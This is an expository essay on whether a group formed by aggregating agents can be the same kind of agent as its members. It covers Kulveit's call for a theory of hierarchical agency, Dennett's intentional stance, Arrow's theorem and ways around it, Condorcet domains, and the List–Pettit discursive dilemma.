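# Whether a group formed by aggregation is the same kind of agent as its members

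## What it means for a group to be the same kind of thing as its members

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers share a broad sense of "agent" as something whose behaviour one can usefully describe in terms of beliefs and goals. People are the standard example, but we also talk about what a company wants, what a government believes or what a trade union will accept, and each of these groups is made up of people with beliefs and goals of their own. Several fields study how the wishes of individuals combine, including social choice theory (the mathematics of voting and collective preference), bargaining theory and the economics of organisations. Their models nearly always start with agents, but the result of combining them varies and is often not an agent.

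When ten employees of a small firm negotiate pay with the owner, a bargaining model represents each person by their beliefs and desires, and its solution is a contract that sets hours and wages. The contract has no beliefs or desires, and it can't negotiate with a supplier. But the firm does negotiate with suppliers, and an economist modeling that negotiation would treat the firm as a single party with a goal such as profit. The economist assumes this party rather than deriving it from the first model. Whether a firm is a bundle of contracts or a decision-maker in its own right is an old dispute in the theory of the firm. When does combining agents produce another agent of the same kind, one that can join a larger group as a member, and what must be given up to get it?

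### Types, closure and combining in stages

The *type* of an object is the kind of mathematical thing it is, such as a number, a ranking or a probability distribution. An *aggregation rule* takes the members' preferences, beliefs or choices and returns one result for the group. If the result always has the same type as the inputs, the rule has *closure*. Mixing paints has closure because the result is another paint, which can be mixed again. Dividing a distance by a time lacks closure because the result is a speed. The bargaining model also lacks it because it takes agents as inputs and returns a contract.

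*Associativity* is the further property that combining members in stages gives the same result as combining them all at once. Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 25 degrees and agree to take the average, which is 21. If the first two settle on 19 between themselves and then average that with the third's 25, they get 22. Averaging temperatures therefore has closure but not associativity. Counting the pair's 19 twice in the second round gives 21 again, but this requires a richer type, a temperature together with a headcount.

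Majority voting between two options has the same problem. Suppose nine people vote on moving office and four are in favour. They are split into three committees of three, with two supporters in the first, two in the second and none in the third. Two of the three committees back the move, so it goes ahead although five of the nine people oppose it.

This literature mostly represents preferences in two ways. A *preference ordering* ranks the options. It compares every pair and contains no cycles, so nobody with such an ordering prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A ranking leaves out how strong the preferences are, so it doesn't determine whether someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice would swap a certain coffee for a coin toss between tea and juice. A *utility function* does determine this, because it gives each outcome a number. If tea is 1, coffee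 is 0.7 and juice is 0, the coin toss averages 0.5 and the person keeps the coffee. An *expected-utility maximiser* has one utility function and one probability distribution over how things may turn out, and picks the act with the highest average utility. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, since doubling them all or adding ten to each changes no choice. This causes no problem for one person, but it does when someone wants to add up the utilities of two people.

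Closure and associativity are easy to satisfy on their own. The rule "do whatever the first member on the list wants" has both, and so does a rule that ignores everybody and always returns the same ranking. It is harder to satisfy them while also respecting the members' preferences. A very weak requirement of this kind is the *Pareto condition*, which says that if every member prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. This rules out the fixed ranking but still allows the first member to be a dictator, so theorists add further conditions, and problems arise when these are combined.

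### The demand for a theory of wholes and parts

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, a team at Charles University in Prague around Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, made this gap a central part of its founding announcement in 2022. The group observed that game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two people, two firms or two countries, and has exact notions of cooperation, threat and defection. It called this tradition "horizontal" and asked for a "vertical game theory" to cover a composite agent and its members, which it called a superagent and its subagents. People already describe vertical relations informally, for example by saying that a movement is turning its followers into cultists, or that a team and the company around it are fighting over the loyalty of the same employees. The group knew of no formalism that describes these situations as precisely as game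 theory describes a price war.

According to the group, social choice theory describes how individuals' preferences are aggregated into a collective preference, but not how the collective affects the individuals. The mathematics of markets covers both directions, since traders set the price and the price influences the traders, but it allows too narrow a range of interactions. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit explained that members in such models interact only through market orders, and that allowing even a few side deals changes the dynamics. Poorer or less capable members may also lose out.

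The announcement conceded in a footnote that sociology, economics, political science and evolutionary biology already partly fill this gap. One reader also pointed out, fairly, that organisational economics contains a great deal of game theory about a firm and its employees, managers and contractors. But in the usual model of that sort, the firm (or its owner) is one more player that contracts with the employee. The employee is not modelled as part of the firm, so the relation is still horizontal.

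In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit turned the complaint into three requirements for a good theory. He presented them in an edited conversation with Claude, a language model, after several failed attempts to write an ordinary introduction.

He first asks that objects at every level have the same type. His example of failure is the case where agents vote and the result is a "contract". He treats this requirement as equivalent to the theory being *scale-free*, meaning that it describes members, groups and groups of groups in the same terms. This is a stronger condition than being hierarchical. Richard Ngo, who has proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", remarked under the post that a theory with three layers doing three different things is hierarchical without being scale-free. A computer's hardware, operating system and programs are like that. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent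 Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets a stricter requirement that also applies to splitting an agent. It must be possible to split the agent into any number of members and recover the original by recombining them, while keeping the structure that the theory requires of a group. The paper also proves that splitting can destroy that structure.

The theory must also be expressive enough for real situations. Kulveit wants to describe conflicts between levels, different beliefs at different levels, and goals that one level has about another, such as a corporation's goal of having more loyal employees. His most telling example, from the conversation with Filan, is a cult. Intuitively, its members have lost some of their agency to the group. But they say they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match the group's. A formalism that represents people only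 by their utility functions therefore can't represent this loss. He contrasts the cult with a well-functioning family, which has some agency of its own and whose members are stronger for belonging to it.

Finally, the objects must represent intentions, meaning beliefs and goals. Kulveit thinks Cartesian Frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, falls short here because its objects are suited to representing actions and have no goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as prediction, though he did not claim in 2024 that it was already sufficient.

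This is one researcher's wish list, and nobody has shown that a single formalism can satisfy all of it. The items may conflict, because simple objects such as numbers combine neatly but cannot describe a cult, while objects rich enough to represent attitudes towards their own members may not combine neatly.

### When a collective counts as an agent

All this presupposes a way to tell which collectives are agents. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real composite agent from agents who just happen to be in one place. As a working test, he borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

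Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. With a chess computer, one can calculate the currents in its circuits (the physical stance), reason from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or suppose that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen (the intentional stance). *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes the method for the third, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this works, the thing is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", according to Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, stresses successful and efficient prediction, not whether the system "really" has beliefs.

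The stance can be applied to groups because it ignores a system's internal structure, and so doesn't require a single brain. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit's test for agency is whether a system has a short, efficient description in terms of beliefs and goals. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is short, while a physical description of the cat would be very long. A corporation passes, because "it wants to enter the Asian market" predicts a lot of its behaviour in a few words. A crowd in a shopping centre probably fails, because the errands of individual shoppers and the physics of crowding explain its behaviour better. In a case of hierarchical agency, at least two levels must pass the test at once. The upper level need not be the more powerful one. For example, a village chess club may be a very weak agent made up of very capable people.

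A reader's review of Kulveit's post gives a formal example of how a group can differ from its members, though the reviewer calls it extremely simplistic. In the example, a choice shows intent if some belief and some utility function would make it the uniquely best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each player, considered alone, can count as having intent. For example, the first player might want the two coins to match and believe that the other will somehow foil any definite choice. Heads and tails would then offer no chance of winning, while tossing would offer a one in two chance.

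The pair can also be treated as one agent that chooses for both players. The double toss gives each of the four results (HH, HT, TH, TT) a probability of one quarter, so its expected utility is the average of their utilities. That average can't exceed the utility of the best result, which the pair could have guaranteed by choosing a face for each coin. No utility function therefore makes the double toss uniquely best, so the two agents don't form a composite agent. If both players had picked heads, the pair would have counted as an agent too.

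The example also shows why a formal result about closure does not settle whether a given collective is an agent. A suitable rule will combine the preferences of everyone in the shopping centre into a utility function, but this does not change how the crowd behaves.

### Objections

One reader of Kulveit's post doubted that the pattern extends to the parts of a single mind. The reader argued that the idea of the mind as a collection of agents has been around since the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. One can model a person that way, but the model is not very useful. The reader expected the same to be true of modeling the components of early general AI systems as agents. On Dennett's test, this is an empirical question to settle case by case, and the objection could be right about cravings and moods but not about firms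 and states. Much depends on how strictly one defines an agent. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a suggestion from Ngo that a part counts as an agent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. A sales department meets that standard, but a desire for tea probably does not.

Other critics think that the scales differ in kind. A second reader of the post, drawing on physics, warned that symmetries break between the micro and the macro level, and that one can hardly predict the emergent patterns of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule) from its parts. This is a reason to doubt that a group will behave like its members, but the two can be the same type of agent without behaving alike. Game theorists model both people and countries as players without assuming that countries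 act like people. The warning does suggest that a scale-free theory may not apply below some scale, just as the equations for flowing water work for a pipe and an ocean but not for a molecule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, put a harsher version of this objection to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. The group had described many boundaries between systems with different goals, including those between governments and AI laboratories and between developers and a single AI. Yudkowsky answered that the boundary between developers and an AI is qualitatively different from the rest, and that the skills it calls for have almost nothing to do with politics. The reply from the group's side traced the disagreement to continuity, saying that the group sees mostly gradual change where Yudkowsky sees sharp boundaries. One reader objected that "continuity"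 bundled together several assumptions that could be true or false separately, and another doubted that it was the real point of disagreement. Yudkowsky's target was the hope that practical lessons carry over from one level to another, and a common mathematical language could exist even if they do not.

A group's size may also affect what it can want. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that collectives of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complicated values, so they fall back on the one aim that everybody can expect everybody else to accept, which is to keep the group in existence. The notes give a handful of examples, such as communist states that turned nationalist, but call this evidence minor. If the conjecture holds, a large group could still be the same type of agent as a person, with far simpler goals than any of its members.

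The hardest objection to dismiss is that agency comes in degrees. Another reader of Kulveit's post noted that people are "fairly agenty", while mobs, corporations and countries are less so, and that groups form and dissolve all the time, whereas most models fix the list of players in advance. *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets the biologist Michael Levin as drawing no line between agents and non-agents, and as holding that a system with a given degree of agency consists of parts with slightly less. The test of short descriptions can accommodate degrees of agency, because a description can be a little shorter or a lot shorter. This is harder to do in formal models. A ranking either contains a cycle or does not, so under a theory that counts only perfect orderings as agents, a country with one small inconsistency is not an agent. A theorist can loosen the definition of the type to include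 the country, but this may make it less informative about individual citizens.

### Three questions for every case

Any proposed way of combining agents invites the same three questions.

1. What type are the members, and what type is the whole?
2. Can the whole enter the same rule again as a member, and if it can, does the grouping change the final result?
3. Can the model describe the whole and its parts acting on each other, so that the group can try to change its members as well as reflect them?

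## Voters who rank options

Social choice theorists usually represent each member of a group solely by a ranking of the options. The most familiar aggregation rule is pairwise majority voting, which compares the options two at a time and ranks one above the other if most voters do.

This works well with two options, but with three it can fail to produce a ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between Athens, Berlin and Cairo for a conference, and rank them as follows.

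- Voter 1: Athens, Berlin, Cairo (ABC)
- Voter 2: Berlin, Cairo, Athens (BCA)
- Voter 3: Cairo, Athens, Berlin (CAB)

Voters 1 and 3 prefer Athens to Berlin, voters 1 and 2 prefer Berlin to Cairo, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Cairo to Athens. These majority preferences form a cycle. Each voter has a favourite city but the group has none, because whichever city it picks, two of the three voters would rather go to one of the others.

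This matters when the group has to act as a member of a larger group. Suppose the three colleagues are the local branch of a professional society that asks every branch for a ranked ballot. The branch has no ranking to submit. Majority voting lacks closure, because it combined three orderings into a result that is not an ordering.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1950 whether a better rule exists. Most earlier researchers had studied the properties of particular voting procedures, but Arrow started from the properties one might want and asked which rules have all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions in their now standard form. For each condition, there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other four.

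| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings | Majority voting among an odd number of people with suitably similar preferences |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group | Always returning the same fixed ranking |
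| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares | Copying one person's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two | The Borda count |

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule satisfies all five.

Unrestricted domain is a demanding condition because the rule must give a result for every combination of rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, which makes 2,197 combinations for three voters.

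The Borda count violates independence. With three options, it gives an option two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for a last place. In the conference vote each city gets three points, so all three tie. Suppose the voters reconsider Berlin, and their rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. Voter 1 still prefers Athens to Cairo, and the other two still prefer Cairo to Athens. But Cairo now has three points and Athens two, so the group ranks Cairo above Athens because its members changed their minds about Berlin.

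Some critics see nothing wrong with that. Gerry Mackie points out that the "irrelevant" option is often relevant in the ordinary sense. Independence requires that the electorate's ranking of Bush and Gore in 2000 not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot. The Borda count always returns a ranking, so a theorist who cares only about closure can get it by dropping independence.

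The condition of social ordering, which economists usually call collective rationality, requires the group to be the same type of thing as its members. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow defined a rational individual by two axioms. The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive, so anyone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. He then imposed the same axioms on society's ranking because it "is also to reflect rational choice-making". The Public Choice Society (2024) likewise describes him as looking for a social ordering whose rationality resembles that of the individual orderings. He built this requirement into the definition of an aggregation rule instead of listing it among his conditions, which makes it easy to overlook that one could give it up.

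His motive was partly practical. A community chooses repeatedly, and sometimes an option is unavailable. A ranking lets it settle its preferences once and then choose the highest-ranked option available.

### The proof

The usual short proof, which WordDisk's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* credits to Amartya Sen and Ariel Rubinstein, starts with a rule that satisfies every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship. A group of voters is *decisive* if, for any options x and y, society ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group does. By the Pareto condition, the group of all voters is decisive. The proof then keeps shrinking a decisive group until only one voter is left.

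This requires an easy test for whether a group is decisive on a pair of options, meaning that society adopts the group's ranking of the pair whatever anyone else wants. If a group G prevails on a single pair, x over y, when everyone outside G ranks y above x, then G is decisive on every pair. Suppose there is a third option z, everyone in G ranks the options in the order x, y, z, and everyone outside G puts y above both x and z. Society ranks x above y because G prevails on that pair, and y above z because all voters do. Since society's preferences are an ordering, it must also rank x above z. But we haven't specified how the outsiders rank x against z, and by independence the position of y cannot affect society's ranking of that pair. So G is decisive on x over z. Repeating the argument with other options shows that G is decisive on every pair.

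Now take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, G1 and G2, and give the voters these rankings.

- G1: x, y, z
- G2: y, z, x
- Everyone else: z, x, y

This is Condorcet's cycle with blocs in place of single voters. All of G1 and G2 prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. If society also ranks y above x, which only G2 wanted, then G2 is decisive by the test. If instead society ranks x at least as high as y, then it must rank x above z, which only G1 wanted, so G1 is decisive. Either way, a smaller group has the power that the larger one had. With a finite number of voters, repeating the argument eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

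Both halves of the argument rely on transitivity, so they don't apply to a rule that may return cycles. This is why majority voting can satisfy the other four conditions.

### Does a group have any rationality to preserve?

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The economist James Buchanan had already drawn a different lesson. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) objected that Arrow had taken a property of individual choosers and transferred it to a collective. He wrote that voting and the market both rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). On this view, the cycle in the conference vote isn't a sign of irrationality, because the three voters want different things, each of them is consistent,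 and there is no fourth party whose wishes should be consistent too. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter on Econlib, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later insisted that a theorist must first specify which decision-making unit is supposed to be rational.

In the 1963 edition of his book on social choice, Arrow changed his defence of transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that it makes a collective choice independent of the path by which people reach it. The conference vote shows the problem he had in mind. If the colleagues first decide between Athens and Berlin and then put the winner against Cairo, they go to Cairo. If they start with Berlin against Cairo, they go to Athens, and if they start with Cairo against Athens, they go to Berlin, so whoever sets the agenda picks the city. Legislatures often decide by a series of pairwise votes,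 and Arrow had found an example in the US Congress, which was choosing between no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to public and parochial schools.

Arrow did not develop this reply, but Charles Plott worked out the idea in 1973. He imagined people dividing the options into batches, choosing from each batch and then choosing among the winners, and he asked when the final choice is the same for every division. It is enough that strict preferences are transitive, even if indifference is not. So the reply justifies only a weaker condition than the one Arrow needed for his theorem.

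Buchanan seems right that we have no reason to expect a group to have an ordering. Arrow's framework doesn't commit anyone to thinking otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* points out that "preference" in social choice theory is partly a term of art and doesn't presuppose that groups have beliefs or desires. But the professional society still wants a ranked ballot from its branch, whether or not the branch really prefers anything. Collective rationality is then a requirement on the ballot, and Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, meeting it means giving up at least one of his other conditions.

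### Settling for a chosen option

The most drastic way to avoid this difficulty is to require the group to produce only a winner instead of a full ranking. Arrow's theorem then no longer applies directly. A kind of closure even survives if each member names a favourite and the group returns the option with the most votes, with some rule for breaking ties, because the inputs and the output are all favourites. But a group that has only a favourite is a poor sort of agent. If that option becomes unavailable, nobody can tell what the group wants instead, and Arrow wanted an ordering for that situation.

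Rules that return a winner can also give voters a reason to lie. Suppose five voters use the Borda count and break ties alphabetically. Three rank the cities ABC and two rank them BCA. Berlin beats Athens by seven points to six. If one of the Athens supporters falsely reports ACB, Berlin drops to six points and Athens wins on the tie-break. Economists call a rule *incentive-compatible* if no voter can ever gain by lying. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three options can win and voters may have any preferences, the only incentive-compatible rules are dictatorships.

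Their theorem covers rules that don't involve chance. Random dictatorship, in which one ballot is drawn at random and followed, gives nobody a reason to lie and has no permanent dictator, but few societies would want to use it for every decision. Proofs of the theorem also connect manipulation with violations of independence, and Iain McLean defends independence on this ground. So the Borda count has closure, but its users have to worry about whether voters rank the options honestly.

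### Settling for a weaker ranking

A smaller concession is to let the group's indifference be intransitive while its strict preferences remain transitive. Economists call such a relation *quasi-transitive*. People's preferences can be like this too. Someone may be unable to taste one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, however much is already in it, and still prefer one spoonful to two. However, Blair and Pollak showed in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that Arrow's dictator reappears if the group's preferences form a semiorder, the standard model of a chooser who doesn't notice small differences.

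Full quasi-transitivity avoids a dictator because the proof no longer works at the step where the decisive group shrinks. If society is indifferent between x and y and prefers y to z, it no longer has to prefer x to z, so neither G1 nor G2 needs to be decisive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper that dates back to 1969, proved that the rules this allows are all what he called liberum veto oligarchies. In these, a fixed set of voters decides every issue on which they agree, and society is indifferent whenever they are divided.

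If groups G and H are both decisive, then so are the people who belong to both. To see why, let G prefer x to y and H prefer y to z, and arrange the remaining preferences so that only the people in both groups prefer x to z. The overlap of all the decisive groups is therefore the smallest decisive group, and its members are the oligarchs.

An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, and an oligarchy of everybody is a unanimity rule, under which the three cities in the conference vote all tie. Letting the group leave pairs unranked instead of declaring ties doesn't help much. Weymark found the same kind of ruling group in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, where society can't rank any pair on which two members of the ruling group disagree. Loosening independence a little isn't enough either. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves that under one such weakening, there is still a set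 of voters with individual vetoes when there are at least four options.

Oligarchies have an advantage for a theory of groups within groups, though. If we lower the standard for members as well, and count anything with transitive strict preferences as an agent, then an oligarchy combines agents of this kind into a group of the same kind. This follows from a more general result in *Computability of simple games* (2007), which covers every rule under which the overlap of two winning groups is always a winning group. So we can have closure if we expect less of an agent and accept a fixed set of members who hold vetoes.

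A preference relation must be at least *acyclic* to be of much use for choosing. An acyclic relation has no cycles of strict preference, so at least one option is unbeaten. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) describes the field as the study of how far social preferences inherit desirable properties from individual ones. Whether they inherit acyclicity depends on the number of options. Suppose a committee of nine considers three options and requires seven votes to place one above another. A cycle would need three blocs of at least seven people, each leaving out at most two. Together the blocs leave out at most six people, so at least three people belong to all of them. Those three would have cyclic preferences themselves, which we have assumed nobody has. Requiring seven votes therefore rules out cycles among three options. By the same reasoning, a committee of nine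 with nine options can rule out cycles only by requiring unanimity.

This again produces vetoes. Under the seven-vote rule, any three members can block a proposal, because only six are left to support it. Blau and Deb showed in 1977 that no choice of rule avoids this, assuming independence, equal treatment of all options, and that an option never suffers from gaining support. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) explains that, by their theorem, every division of the electorate into five coalitions gives at least one coalition a veto when there are five options. If there are at least as many options as voters, some individual has a veto. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) replaced the last two assumptions with the Pareto condition and found that when options outnumber voters, some individual can veto at least a critical number of pairwise decisions.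 As the number of options grows, the share of all pairs that this person can veto approaches one.

One escape weakens independence and requires only that the result be acyclic. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* defends a rule called Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority win in each cycle. Nobody has a veto under this rule, and at least one option is always unbeaten. In the conference vote, the three wins are equally narrow, so Split Cycle discards them all. The rule is a sensible way to run an election, but its result in general need not be an ordering, so a branch that uses it may still be unable to fill in a ranked ballot.

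### Restricting what voters may want

The other approach is to keep the ordering and give up unrestricted domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa ranks the temperatures hot, warm, cold; Mama, cold, warm, hot; and Baby, warm, hot, cold. Each bear has an ideal temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Majority voting ranks warm first, hot second and cold last. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences along a common scale always get an ordering from majority voting, and that the median voter's favourite comes top.

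The group's ranking is also single-peaked. With three temperatures, a ranking is single-peaked if it doesn't put warm last. For the group to rank warm last, a majority would have to prefer hot to warm and a majority would have to prefer cold to warm. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who would have to rank warm last, but no voter does. The same reasoning applies to any three points on a longer scale.

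In *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (2015), Puppe and Slinko study this kind of closure in general. A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings such that voters whose preferences all come from the set never produce a majority cycle. Sen's 1966 test for such a set requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Puppe and Slinko call a Condorcet domain *closed* if, whenever an odd number of voters all have rankings from the domain, their majority ranking also belongs to it.

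Not every Condorcet domain is closed. Suppose three voters rank four options BACD, BCDA and CBAD. Majority voting gives BCAD, which none of them holds. Adding BCAD to the set makes it closed, and Puppe and Slinko prove that any Condorcet domain can be closed this way. To see why the added ranking causes no cycles, suppose it formed one with two of the original rankings, R1 and R2. Replace the added ranking with the n voters whose majority produced it, and add n voters who hold R1 and n who hold R2. Where R1 and R2 disagree about a pair, their supporters cancel out and the original n voters decide. Where they agree, their supporters outvote the rest. The 3n voters would produce the same cycle using only rankings from the original set, which is impossible in a Condorcet domain.

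In some closed domains the group always agrees with one of its members. A small example from *Coxeter Condorcet domains* (2026) contains only the rankings BAC, BCA and CBA. Along this list, each pair of options changes places at most once. Puppe and Slinko show that in such *single-crossing* domains the majority ranking of an odd electorate is that of the middle voter. They also show that the only other domains in which the group always agrees with a member are some special ones with exactly four rankings. Who is in the middle depends on everyone else's preferences, so the middle voter is not a dictator. Closed domains also allow many incentive-compatible rules, so they offer a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as well as Arrow's.

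The drawback is that this limits the preferences members may have. A maximal single-peaked domain on n options contains 2ⁿ⁻¹ rankings (*Generalisation of the Danilov-Karzanov-Koshevoy Construction for Peak-Pit Condorcet Domains*, 2020). That is four of the six possible rankings for three options, but only 512 of more than 3.6 million for ten.

Group preferences can also fail to be transitive when the number of voters is even. Suppose one voter ranks the options CAB and another ranks them BCA. Both rankings are single-peaked along the scale B, C, A. The voters tie on A against B and on B against C, but both prefer C to A, so the group's preferences are not transitive. Moulin proposes adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

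The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes moves real voters toward preferences this orderly. If so, the group helps create the conditions under which it can have an ordering. Arrow's framework cannot represent the group's influence on its members, because it treats their rankings as given.

### Closure without associativity

Closed Condorcet domains allow voting in any number of stages. When an odd number of voters form a district, their majority ranking belongs to the same domain as their individual rankings, so an odd number of districts can then vote by majority in the same way. No cycle appears at any level, but the winner may depend on how the districts are drawn.

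The earlier vote on the office move shows this with only two options. The two possible rankings form a closed domain, yet the move won with four votes against five because the three groups split 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3. Regrouping the same nine people so that they split 3–0, 1–2 and 0–3 makes the move lose. With more levels, an even smaller share of voters can win. With three levels of three, 8 voters out of 27 can be enough, and with four levels, 16 out of 81, which is less than a fifth.

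Plott's path independence concerns how the options are divided into batches, so it does not prevent the result from changing when voters are divided into districts. This can happen even with only two options, when there is only one pairwise vote to hold.

The obvious fix is for districts to report their tallies instead of their verdicts. Adding 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3 gives 4–5, so the office move loses however the districts are drawn. With more than two options, each district would report a tally for every pair. A single voter can then be represented as a set of tallies with one vote in each, so voters and districts have the same type, and adding tallies is associative. If preferences are unrestricted, the totals can still form a cycle, as they do for Athens, Berlin and Cairo. In a closed Condorcet domain with an odd number of voters overall, the totals always give a ranking from the domain.

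Aggregation can satisfy both closure and associativity if voters' preferences are similar enough and each district gets as many votes as it has people. A federation that gives each member state one vote does not meet the second condition, so its decisions depend on where the borders are.

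## Judges who vote on connected claims

Rankings represent what voters want but not what they believe, and many groups have to settle questions of fact before they can act. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (claim p) and the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract (claim q).

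| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". This happens because different majorities accept p and q, and only judge 1 belongs to both. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the pattern in courts with several judges, and legal scholars call it the *doctrinal paradox*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group whose members reason together about connected claims.

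Their workplace example is more extreme. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

Claims joined by "or" cause the same problem. In Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a defendant gets a retrial if there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

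The votes don't have to take place on the same day either. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes limit what it can sensibly decide, whatever most of its members now think about the other programmes. Any group that keeps a record of its past decisions will face this problem regularly.

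### The List–Pettit theorem

A judgment here is a yes or no to a claim, without degrees of confidence. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are *complete* (the member accepts every claim under discussion or its negation), *consistent* (the member never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (the member accepts every claim under discussion that follows from the others they accept). These properties define the type of agent in this case. The group's judgments should have them too, and the aggregation rule should meet three conditions.

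- Universal domain: as with Arrow's unrestricted domain, members may hold any judgments that have these properties.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all this for a group of two or more if the claims include p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

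The court is enough to show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many members support it. In the court, p, q, and "not both p and q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a claim it has refused to accept.

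For a larger court with an odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both p and q and the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so their support remains equal. For an even number of judges, we can suppose that half accept "p and q" and half reject it. The claim and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

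This result closely resembles Arrow's theorem, but neither straightforwardly implies the other, as a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), explains. The newer theorem's anonymity condition is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and its systematicity condition is stronger than his independence condition, which lets a group treat one pair of options differently from another. But Arrow's theorem requires the Pareto condition and the newer one doesn't, so the newer theorem applies even to rules that override unanimous opinion.

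The two frameworks also differ in how much they can represent. If we treat the conference vote as a vote on claims such as "Athens is better than Berlin", and everyone agrees that "better than" is transitive, the majority cycle becomes an inconsistent set of judgments. Translating in the other direction is harder because a judge's votes on p and q show only the judge's favourite among the four possible pairs of answers, not how the judge ranks the other three. In an example from List and Pettit, the judges' favourites produce the discursive dilemma, but their full rankings produce no cycle because one pair of answers beats each of the others in a majority vote.

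### Ways out

Some ways around the problem are familiar from the voting case. Majority voting gives consistent results if we can line up the members so that, for every claim, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. As with single-crossing rankings, the majority in an odd-sized group then always agrees with the middle member. Our three judges can't be lined up this way. The votes on p and q require judge 1 to stand in the middle, but judge 1 is the only one who supports liability, so there would be an opponent on each side.

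The group could also copy one member's judgments, or let a chair decide whenever the majorities conflict. Or it could accept only claims with very large majorities. With k claims (counting a claim and its negation as one), a threshold of more than (k−1)/k guarantees consistency, for the same reason that requiring seven votes out of nine ruled out cycles among three options. The court votes on three claims, so each needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which for three judges means all of them. No claim gets all three votes, so the court has no view on any of them. List and Pettit expect most groups that need broad agreement to end up in "a state of suspended animation".

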